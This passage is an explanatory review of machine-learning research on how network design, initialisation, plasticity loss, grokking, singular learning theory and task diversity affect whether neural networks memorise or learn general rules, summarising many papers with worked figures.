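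Changes to the transformer since 2017 made much less difference. Gundlach and colleagues built a transformer with older normalisation, position encoding and other components, and its loss fell with computing power at nearly the same rate as the modern version's. Most individual changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Their largest network had only 29 million weights, so their conclusions about bigger systems are extrapolations. They attribute about 72 per cent of the efficiency gains they could account for by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed published models without running new experiments, had put the transformer's share of nine years of gains at about 20 per cent.

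Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, compared a transformer with a hybrid network at a much larger scale. The transformer was Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, and the hybrid replaced three out of every four of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer. The two training runs also differed in a few minor settings, so Merrill and colleagues trained matched pairs of smaller networks with up to about a billion weights.

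In those smaller runs, they modelled the part of the loss that comes from having too little data as B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. The exponent β did not differ measurably between the designs, but B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. With β fixed at 0.22, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data to reduce this part of the loss to the same level. Their full formula projects that the transformer needs 1.3 times as much data as the hybrid at a billion weights and 1.9 times as much at 70 billion. The hybrid's advantage is worthwhile, but a transformer can make up for it with more data.

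Merrill and colleagues suggest that the hybrid learns from less data because it can express more of the small tasks that make up language. The LSTM doesn't fit a simple version of this idea. It is recurrent, so it doesn't have a transformer's fixed-depth limit, yet it learned from text much less efficiently. One likely reason is its fixed-size memory, which makes it hard to look up details from far back in the input. In Merrill and colleagues' small programming tests, a purely recurrent network recalled the right entry from a list of 128 only 68 per cent of the time, while the transformer was almost perfect. The transformer did badly at tracking changing variables, and the hybrid did well at both tasks.

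A network's design therefore matters most when it rules out something the task needs, such as a long chain of steps or access to distant details. Among designs that can do both, the measured differences seem to be more about efficiency. However, these comparisons measured only loss and familiar benchmarks, so none of them tested general capability directly.

### Keeping the signal alive

Even if the right weights exist, gradient descent has to reach them from random starting weights. In a deep network, the input has to pass forward through every layer, and the gradient has to pass back through them to update the early layers. If each layer multiplies the signal by 0.9, only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of it is left after 100 layers, and the early layers barely learn. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000 times, and training becomes unstable.

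The first remedy is to choose the size of the random starting weights. Suppose a unit adds up m inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with mean 0 and variance v. The average square of the total is mv times the average square of the inputs. Many networks then apply a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which halves the average square. The overall factor is therefore mv/2, which equals 1 when v = 2/m. This choice, called Kaiming initialisation, gives the starting weights a standard deviation of 0.0625 when a unit has 512 inputs.

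Good initial weights are not enough, because training soon changes them. Normalisation layers rescale the numbers passing through the network to a standard size, which stops small errors from multiplying. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + F(x) instead of F(x). This gives the signal a direct path past the layer that multiplies it by exactly 1, and the gradient can pass back along the same path. Transformers rely on both techniques.

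These remedies make sure that a gradient of reasonable size reaches every layer. They cannot guarantee that it points anywhere useful.

### Procedures that are hard to find

Parity, the task of deciding whether a hidden set of bits contains an odd number of ones, is the clearest example. If 3 bits out of 50 are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets, and if 10 are relevant, there are about 10 billion. Each label provides up to one bit of information, so about 15 well-chosen labels could in principle identify the set in the first case, and 34 in the second. A standard method for solving equations also finds the set quickly when the labels contain no errors. Gradient descent still has trouble because a nearly correct set predicts no better than chance.

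Training can still succeed when the hidden set is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. Given a suitable step size, every standard configuration solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The 2017 proof about parity allowed hidden sets of any size, so it is consistent with this result. With 30 bits, only 27,405 of the billion or so possible sets contain exactly four. The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of the string length n, with an exponent proportional to the number k of relevant bits. When n is 50, for example, n^k is 125,000 for k = 3 and about 10¹⁷ for k = 10.

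In most of the runs, the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then suddenly dropped. Barak and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests that the network was making gradual progress before the drop. The gradient is slightly different for weights attached to the relevant bits, and training amplifies that difference little by little, long before it affects the error. They also found good evidence that the network was not searching at random. A random search should sometimes succeed almost at once, yet none of a million runs did, and the time to success depended much more on a network's starting weights than on which examples it saw. Training can therefore be productive while the loss curve is flat, but an engineer cannot tell from the curve when, or whether, the drop will come.

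A target is much easier to learn if parts of it are useful on their own. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of three bits is their product, x₁x₂x₃. Compare these two targets:

f = x₁x₂x₃

g = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

No single bit or pair of bits predicts anything about f, but x₁ alone predicts part of g, so gradient descent can find it. Once the network depends on x₁, the second term of g makes x₂ useful, and then the third term does the same for x₃. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with a number they call the leap. The leap is the largest number of new bits the network has to find at once when the terms are arranged in the best order for learning. It is 3 for f and 1 for g.

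Abbe and colleagues conjecture that with d input bits, training time grows roughly as d raised to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is below 2. For 50 bits, ignoring constants, that gives 125,000 for f and 2,500 for g. The difference becomes enormous for longer products. A ten-bit parity has a leap of 10, but a sum of products that builds up to the same ten-bit product one bit at a time has a leap of 1. Abbe and colleagues have proved a version of the conjecture only for two-layer networks, a particular class of targets and training with some technical restrictions. But the idea fits the parity experiments well, and it explains why one function may be much harder to learn than another that a network can express just as easily.

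Intermediate steps may also have helped in the shuffle experiments. Merrill and Sabharwal gave their transformers the correct order after every shuffle, so a network could master short lists first and build on them. The transformers that struggled with free swapping in the 2026 tests had to give the final state. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only a possible explanation for the different results. Putting easier examples first is not a reliable substitute, since it made almost no difference to most of the networks in the 2026 tests.

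### When a network loses the ability to learn

Training can also make a network worse at learning new tasks, which *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) calls loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

In their main experiment, they trained networks on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two classes of ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses. Each had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the networks went through the training images 250 times before moving on. The tasks did not become harder, so a falling score would mean the networks were learning less well. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network with no hidden layers, or worse.

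The damage also appeared when the old examples remained available. Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on five classes of small photographs, then added five classes at a time up to 100, keeping the earlier ones in the training data. At first, its earlier learning helped it do better than a fresh network trained on the same photographs. After 40 classes this advantage began to turn into a disadvantage, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the fresh network's. The network had careful initialisation, normalisation and residual connections, so the usual remedies for signal loss did not prevent the problem.

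In reinforcement learning the effect could be drastic even when the task stayed the same. A simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then its performance collapsed. By 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. One reason is that an agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which changes the data it learns from.

After long training, many units in these networks had stopped responding to almost any input, others had become near copies of one another, and the weights had often grown large. This left gradient descent with far fewer different features to build on than it has in a new network, where the weights are small and varied.

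The remedies aim to restore it. L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, kept the image networks learning over 5,000 tasks. Dohare and colleagues got even better results with their own method, continual backpropagation. It keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes, and occasionally gives the least useful one new random input weights. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not disturb what the network already does. In the test with 100 classes, the method replaced roughly one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 steps, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. Some popular techniques made the problem worse, including normalisation, even though it helps stop signals from fading.

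It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, which Dohare and colleagues could not afford to test. In another of their experiments, on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones, though even the largest lost some. They also found that the problem may not arise over a small number of tasks, and a language model usually goes through only a few stages of training on very mixed data. Olmo Hybrid is mildly reassuring. After nearly 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, Merrill and colleagues trained it further on selected data, and its average score on mathematics rose from 27.0 to 61.2 per cent. It could evidently still learn, but we can't tell whether it had lost some of its ability to learn without comparing it to a fresh network trained on the same material.

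## Why does training sometimes settle on a general rule and sometimes on memorised answers?

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training examples but give different outputs on new ones. Which setting training reaches depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it tend towards one solution over others that fit equally well.

### Why every learner needs a bias

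Suppose a learner has to label each three-bit string 0 or 1. The eight strings can be labelled in 256 ways. After the learner has seen the correct labels for six strings, four labellings still fit, one for each way of labelling the last two. If all 256 were equally likely at the start, any method of guessing would get one of the last two right on average. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalises this result by showing that, averaged over all possible targets, no learner does better than any other on inputs it has not seen.

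Zhang and colleagues' random labels came close to this situation, since every labelling of the photographs was equally likely. Real targets have regularities, such as the similarity of one cat to another. A learner generalises when its bias suits those regularities, but the same bias must make it do worse on other targets.

### How a short description limits the error

A preference for solutions with short descriptions comes with a mathematical guarantee. Choose a code for writing solutions as strings of bits before looking at the data. Suppose training produces a solution that takes K bits, using n examples drawn independently from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error (its error rate on new examples from that source) exceeds its training error by at most

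√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For one solution chosen in advance, the probability that the gap is larger than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But training uses the data to select a solution, so the selected solution may fit the data by luck. The proof therefore divides the total risk δ among all the solutions, giving each K-bit solution a share of 2^(−K)δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to that share and solving for ε gives the formula.

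With a million examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.06 for a solution of 10,000 bits and about 0.59 for one of a million bits. A limit of 0.59 is useless for a yes-or-no question, because random guessing is wrong only half the time. A table of random labels from ten classes needs about 3.3 bits per example, so K grows in proportion to n and the limit stays above 1 however much data there is.

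The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. The proof uses the training error to estimate the true error, and a sample from one source provides no information about error on another. A guarantee about new tasks would need a large sample of tasks, and a network can memorise tasks, not only examples.

The formula also doesn't guarantee that training will find a short solution when one exists. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in small networks that memorise their examples and only much later learn the rule behind them.

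### How a network moves from memorising to a rule

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Modulo 97, 90 + 10 is 3. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size.

In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but barely generalised to the other half until about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy there became nearly perfect only after close to a million. They called this late improvement grokking.

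The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a table of five-object shuffles, with 25 to 30 per cent of the entries used for training, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. On some tables, the networks did not generalise in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they failed on the remaining entries even after memorising as much as 95 per cent of the table.

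Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113. The trained network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It stores the cosine and sine of that angle and combines them with those of b, using a standard identity:

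cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. The result is the point reached by turning through both angles. Because a full turn leads back to the start, the numbers wrap around correctly. For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 only when c is right. On a single circle the nearest wrong answers score about 0.998, which is too close to 1 to be reliable. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, since a wrong answer that scores well on one circle usually scores badly on another.

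When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies improved performance slightly. The researchers could therefore track the general circuit and the memorised answers separately during training.

| Phase | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss fell, without any use of the five frequencies |
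| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The network relied more and more on the circles, but test loss stayed high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded and test loss suddenly fell |

The general circuit had therefore formed before the test results showed it, much like the hidden progress that Barak and colleagues found in networks learning parity. Weight decay seems to have driven the change. Like L2 regularisation, it pulls every weight towards zero, so weights that do little to reduce the loss gradually disappear. The general circuit could answer the training questions with smaller weights, which made the memorised answers redundant. These networks did not grok without weight decay or another technique for discouraging memorisation.

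Related circuits appear elsewhere. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer multiplies modulo a prime by turning the problem into addition, as people once did with logarithms. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the same task can produce different circuits under different training settings. All of these solutions are narrow. A network that has learned addition modulo 113 can add every pair of numbers in its table, but it can't add modulo 114.

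### Why the rule can replace the memorised answers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the change as a competition between circuits. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, and it becomes more confident as the correct answer's score increases relative to the others. Even when every training answer is right, more confidence reduces the loss, but it usually requires larger weights, and weight decay shrinks weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights, so training with weight decay strengthens efficient circuits at the expense of inefficient ones.

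On this account, grokking occurs when a memorising circuit and a general circuit both fit the training data, and the general one is more efficient but takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with these conditions, and it reproduced the delayed fall in test loss. The test loss never fell when they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one. When both circuits were equally quick to learn, the test loss fell along with the training loss from the beginning.

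A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because each extra example is another answer to store, which takes more weight. A general circuit already gives the right answer for the extra examples, so it needs no change. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size, and the general rule more efficient above it.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough correctly labelled data that almost all of their output came from the general circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce a given score, while the general ones did not.

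They then took networks that had learned the whole table and trained them further on a small part of it. The theory predicts that such a network will go back to memorising if the part is smaller than the critical size. This happened, and test accuracy dropped sharply from very high to nearly zero. As predicted, the drop came at the same size for different strengths of weight decay. The networks saw no new material, so this was not ordinary forgetting, which is caused by learning something else.

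The theory also allows for a mixture of the two circuits near the critical size. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, 83 per cent in one case. Six is few, and the theory did not strictly require any. The return to memorising is better evidence because the theory predicted it before anyone had reported it.

### Is weight decay necessary?

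Grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' million-step run, so Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent has some other, weaker tendency to favour efficient circuits.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found a reason why networks without weight decay often fail to grok. Once a network has memorised its examples, gradient descent mostly makes its scores larger without changing its answers. The computer turns these scores into probabilities using the sum of their exponentials, which it stores with limited precision. When the correct answer's score is roughly 16 ahead of the others, rounding removes the others' contributions to that sum. The loss then becomes exactly zero, and the part of the gradient that strengthens the correct answer disappears.

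When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, networks that had been stuck at chance on new examples grokked without weight decay, even as their weights grew substantially. The team also removed the part of each update that only enlarged the scores, which largely eliminated the delay. Grokking therefore does not require shrinking weights. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a mathematical model, where weight decay can change the delay but is not required for it. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) notes that penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights can also produce delayed generalisation, so small weights are not the only kind of simplicity that matters.

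Weight size can still affect how long grokking takes. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, rescaled a network's weights after every step to keep their overall size constant. The networks grokked at every size tested near the usual one, but took longer with larger weights. By their fitted curve, an increase of a tenth of the usual size roughly doubles the time needed. A common form of normalisation altered this effect. The evidence comes from one group working with small networks.

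The amount of data seems to matter more than the size of the network. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) compared 384 training set-ups on modular arithmetic. In the fitted formula, doubling the data makes the network generalise about four times sooner, compared with only 1.2 times sooner for doubling its width.

Song and Ye (2026) show in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* that a network with room to memorise may still learn the rule first. They measured how long transformers of various sizes took to learn modular division and to memorise the same quantity of random labels. Their networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight. Half the table for division modulo 113 contains about 43,000 bits if the answers are treated as random, so roughly 55,000 weights should be enough to memorise it. Yet small networks with more than enough capacity for their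 tables generalised without delay, because they learned the rule faster than they could memorise the answers. As networks grew, memorising sped up more than learning the rule did, and a delay appeared before they generalised. The network size at which memorising became faster did not exactly match the size at which the delay began, but the two were correlated across tables of different sizes.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression. The delay in grokking therefore depends on how fast different solutions develop, but it doesn't explain why general solutions are available and favoured.

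### Does the bias come from the optimiser or from the network?

Gradient descent may favour simple solutions. Alternatively, most of the weight settings that fit the data may already compute simple rules, so almost any method of choosing among them would find one. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) examines the second possibility with a deliberately crude learner, which picks at random from all the weight settings within a fixed range that fit the training examples.

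The paper proves that this learner generalises if a small network can compute the target. For example, a network 1,000 units wide can contain one 10 units wide that computes the right rule. The small network occupies 10 units of each layer, and the other 990 are set to always output zero. The weights leading out of those 990 units multiply zero, so they can take any value. In a layer with a million weights, 990,000 are free. The remaining weights have to stay within narrow ranges, but an enormous number of the large network's possible settings still closely reproduce the small network.

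As the training data grows, fewer bad solutions fit it. A rule that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has a probability of 0.9ⁿ of fitting n random examples, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ for 1,000 examples. Weight settings that implement the correct rule fit any number of examples. With enough data, they outnumber the bad solutions so heavily that a random choice among the solutions that fit will almost certainly be good.

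For a large network of width W and depth D and a small one of width w and depth d, the error is at most of the order of wdWD/n, where n is the number of training examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. The amount of data needed therefore depends partly on the size of the rule, not only on everything the network could represent.

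The theorem also holds when some labels are wrong, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If a constant fraction of labels is wrong, the limit on the error is of the order of that fraction times W. For a network 1,000 units wide, this limit is informative only when far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could run their learner in practice, because there is no feasible way to draw weights at random from those that fit.

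The optimiser still affects whether a network generalises. A small network can compute parity, so Madhow and Wang's learner would generalise given enough examples, but gradient descent may never find suitable weights. The optimiser also affects how much data a network needs. In Power and colleagues' shuffle experiments, with the same network and task, weight decay more than halved the number of examples required compared with most of the other changes they tried. Simple rules can be common among the solutions because of how weights map to functions, but the optimiser determines whether and when training reaches one.

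### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory provides a way to measure how many weight settings near a solution work almost as well as the solution itself. As ε becomes small, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and a smaller λ means there are more such settings.

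In a network with two weights, if the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so the exponent λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and the second weight has no effect, these settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the strip by a factor of only 10.

The theory applies to Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a probability according to how well it explains the data. For n examples, the probability of a region around a solution with training loss L is approximately e^(−F), where

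F = nL + λ ln n

If two solutions fit n examples equally well, the odds in favour of the one with the smaller coefficient grow as n raised to the difference between their coefficients. With a difference of 2 and 1,000 examples, the odds are about a million to one. This preference is closely related to description length. A region that fills one part in 2^K of the space of possible weights takes about K bits to specify, so larger regions have shorter descriptions.

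In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the theory to describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high coefficient to a general one with a low one. They derived formulas for simple two-layer networks that learn addition modulo p. In the typical case, each hidden unit adds (3p − 1)/2 to the coefficient, or 169 when p is 113. A solution that effectively uses a quarter of the units can therefore have about a quarter of the coefficient. In their experiments, estimates of the coefficient during training tracked the start of generalisation.

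Cullen and colleagues distinguish which solution the theory favours from when gradient descent moves to it, and their formulas address only the first. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* similarly argues that an explanation of grokking has to show why test performance stays poor after training accuracy is already high. The coefficient is also hard to measure. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls measuring it "extremely non-trivial" and relies on an approximate sampling method.

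### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

Useful language models need both general rules and memorised answers, although grokking can give the impression that a network must discard its memorised answers to learn a rule. English verbs usually form the past tense with "-ed", but "go" becomes "went", and no rule gives the capital of France. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this combination in a setting simple enough to solve mathematically.

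Each training example is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, a fixed rule sets the label to the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers. The remaining fraction ε, called "facts", have random labels. The learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the labels of the facts, without being told which training examples are facts. If ε is 0.1, about 5 per cent of the labels contradict the rule, because about half of the random labels agree with it by chance.

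During training, a network cannot distinguish these facts from mistakes in the data. Research on noisy labels usually examines only whether a network can tolerate them, whereas Farné and colleagues count a forgotten fact as an error. Their analysis of simple models shows that enough spare capacity lets one model recover the rule and store the facts. Stronger regularisation may still improve performance on the rule while erasing some facts. With certain models, a single solution achieves the best possible performance on the rule and recalls every fact.

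Description length shows why a few exceptions need not ruin generalisation. Suppose a rule takes 10,000 bits and there are 1,000 exceptions at 50 bits each. Together they take 60,000 bits, and with a million examples the limit on the gap between training and test error rises from about 0.06 to 0.14. Memorising exceptions makes the limit too high to be useful only when they are a substantial part of the data.

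Farné and colleagues also tried a version of the task based on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Models with fixed features showed the same trade-off between learning the rule and memorising the facts. Deeper networks, which learn their own features, substantially reduced this trade-off, generalising better while still recalling the facts.

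## How much variety must the training tasks have?

If all of a network's training problems come from the same fifty tasks, it can memorise those tasks and learn only to recognise which one a problem comes from. It will then do well on new examples of those tasks but badly on any other task. To find out how many tasks it takes to prevent this, researchers train small transformers on artificial tasks that they can count, and for which they can calculate what a memorising solution and a general solution would each predict.

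### Linear regression with a limited pool of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used tasks that each consist of eight hidden slopes. The network reads up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs and one output. The output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its slope, plus a little noise. The network has to predict each output from the examples before it, so it must work out the slopes as it reads.

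The researchers drew a fixed pool of tasks at random from a bell-shaped distribution, and all the slopes used in training came from that pool. They tested the network on fresh slopes from the same distribution. The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences of examples, whatever the size of the pool. With 64 tasks, it trained on about two million sequences from each, and with 32,768 tasks, about 3,900.

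If the pool contains every task there is, the best estimate of the slopes is an average of the known tasks, weighted by how well each one fits the examples so far:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here wᵢ is the list of slopes for task i, xⱼ and yⱼ are the inputs and output of example j, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the weights pᵢ add up to 1. If any slopes from the bell-shaped distribution are possible, the best estimate comes from ridge regression, which fits slopes to the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero to allow for noise:

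ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains all the inputs, y contains all the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. With a single slope, the formula reduces to Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

In a simple case with one slope, the pool contains only +1 and −1, and the noise and the bell-shaped distribution of slopes both have a variance of 1. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the network is given four examples, all with x = 1 and y = 2. The squared errors add up to 4 for the slope +1 and 36 for −1, so their weights are in the ratio e⁻² to e⁻¹⁸, and the first estimator gives almost exactly 1.0. Ridge regression gives 1.6. After 100 such examples ridge regression reaches 1.98, but the first estimator still gives 1.0, because no average of +1 and −1 can be higher. The first estimator is more accurate on tasks from the pool. If the true slope is 1 and all four outputs are 1, it gives 0.999, while ridge regression gives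 only 0.8. Since the training tasks all come from the pool, memorising it gives the lowest possible training loss.

With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer performed like the first estimator, close to optimal on tasks from the pool and poor on new ones. With larger pools, it behaved more like ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the first estimator could.

Raventós and colleagues then kept each pool of tasks fixed and trained on two or four times as many sequences. With smaller pools, the extra training made the network more specialised to those tasks. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect reversed, and extra training brought the network closer to ridge regression and improved its performance on new tasks, even though memorising the pool would have achieved a lower training loss.

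The transformer also did better on new tasks than a blurred version of the first estimator, even though the researchers chose the amount of blur that worked best on those tasks. This suggests that the transformer wasn't just storing an imprecise copy of the pool, which would also have let it handle tasks near the known ones.

A network evidently needs only a sparse sample of the possible tasks. When the researchers doubled the number of slopes from 8 to 16 and again to 32, the threshold only doubled each time, from about 2¹⁴ tasks to 2¹⁵ and then 2¹⁶, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, found the same proportionality in a simplified transformer that they could solve mathematically.

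### Why is there a threshold?

One explanation is that a network without the capacity to store 30,000 tasks has to solve them some other way. In line with this, a smaller, four-layer network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. However, widening the larger network made no difference, so it may already have had spare capacity.

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) argue that whether a network memorises or generalises depends on which it learns to do faster. Their network sees 100 labelled items, then one of those items again without its label. It can look up the label in the input or store the labels of all the training items in its weights. It memorised the labels when the training set had fewer than about 10,000 items, and learned to look them up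 when the set was larger.

Their analysis treats the two solutions as separate circuits whose outputs add together. Gradient descent strengthens a circuit only while there is loss left to reduce, so if the memorising circuit finishes first, the lookup circuit stops developing. The time needed to memorise the items grows roughly in proportion to their number raised to the power 0.7. Learning to look labels up takes about the same time however many items there are, but longer when the input is longer. The threshold is the number of items at which the two times are equal.

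The theory predicts that the threshold grows as the input length to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. The memorising part's capacity cannot explain this threshold, because that part could learn up to 50,000 items when trained alone. Near the threshold, runs that differed only in their random starting weights either learned the lookup fairly early or never learned it.

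Whether the lookup circuit formed also depended on a slight imbalance in the labels. In a random sample of 100 labels, one label is usually slightly more common than the other, and the repeated item is slightly more likely to have the common label. This gives gradient descent a small push towards using the labels in the input. When Nguyen and Reddy put exactly 50 of each label in every input, the threshold rose greatly, and in many runs the network never learned to look labels up. The number of tasks alone therefore did not determine the outcome, even in this simple setting.

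A third account, from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, is a trade-off between fit and complexity. The memorising solution fits the training data better, but its description gets longer with every task in the pool, while the general solution's stays the same. They model the network's preference for memorising as

log odds = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − C

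N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising solution's advantage in training loss, and C is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ and α describe how quickly training data changes the network's behaviour. Early in training, the penalty dominates, which favours the general solution. Later, the evidence from the memorising solution's lower training loss may outweigh the penalty.

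The researchers estimated the complexity of each solution by running ordinary compression programs on its code and data. After fitting only three constants to some of the training runs, they predicted the outputs of transformers under other conditions very accurately, in regression and in two other kinds of task. Their fits also suggest that wider networks penalise complexity less, and so memorise more. This account describes the networks' behaviour well but doesn't explain how gradient descent produces the preference for simpler solutions. The competition between circuits could be the mechanism.

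### Two thresholds

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that speed and capacity each set a separate threshold. They used sequences that move among ten states. Each task is a table of 100 probabilities that gives the chance of each next state after each current one. The general solution counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence. The memorising solution identifies which table produced the sequence and retrieves it, which takes fewer observations than counting.

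Below about 94 tasks, the network only memorised. The researchers showed that this lower threshold depends on how fast the network learns the general circuit and how fast it memorises. Slowing the learning of the general circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by telling part of the network which task it was facing, raised the threshold tenfold.

Above 94 tasks, the network found the general solution first but switched to memorising with further training. The delay before the switch grew with the number of tasks K, roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)². By this formula, the delay is 25 times as long with 6,300 tasks as with 3,500, and it becomes infinite at 7,000. With more tasks than that, the network should keep the general solution however long it trains, because it cannot store and recall so many tables.

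The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation to unlimited training time. A different method, based on the fraction of tasks the network had memorised, gave about 5,000. The number is also specific to this network. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that recalls the tables cut the critical number of tasks by a factor of ten.

These results help explain the regression experiment. Below their threshold, Raventós and colleagues also saw the network approach ridge regression and then move away from it. Above it, the network no longer moved away, so their threshold looks more like the upper threshold of Gibson and colleagues than the lower one. Nguyen and Reddy's threshold looks like the lower one.

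Wurgaft and colleagues doubt that the retreat ever fully stops, because their networks still drifted slowly towards memorising even when task diversity was high. Raventós and colleagues had trained some networks four times as long without seeing such a drift, but a longer run might have revealed one. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' own formula, the delay can become infinite when there are so many tasks that the two solutions make nearly the same predictions. In practice, a very slow drift is hard to distinguish from none. Gautam Reddy co-wrote all three papers that explain the threshold, so the explanations have had less independent testing than one might expect from three papers.

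### Why in-context learning can appear and then fade

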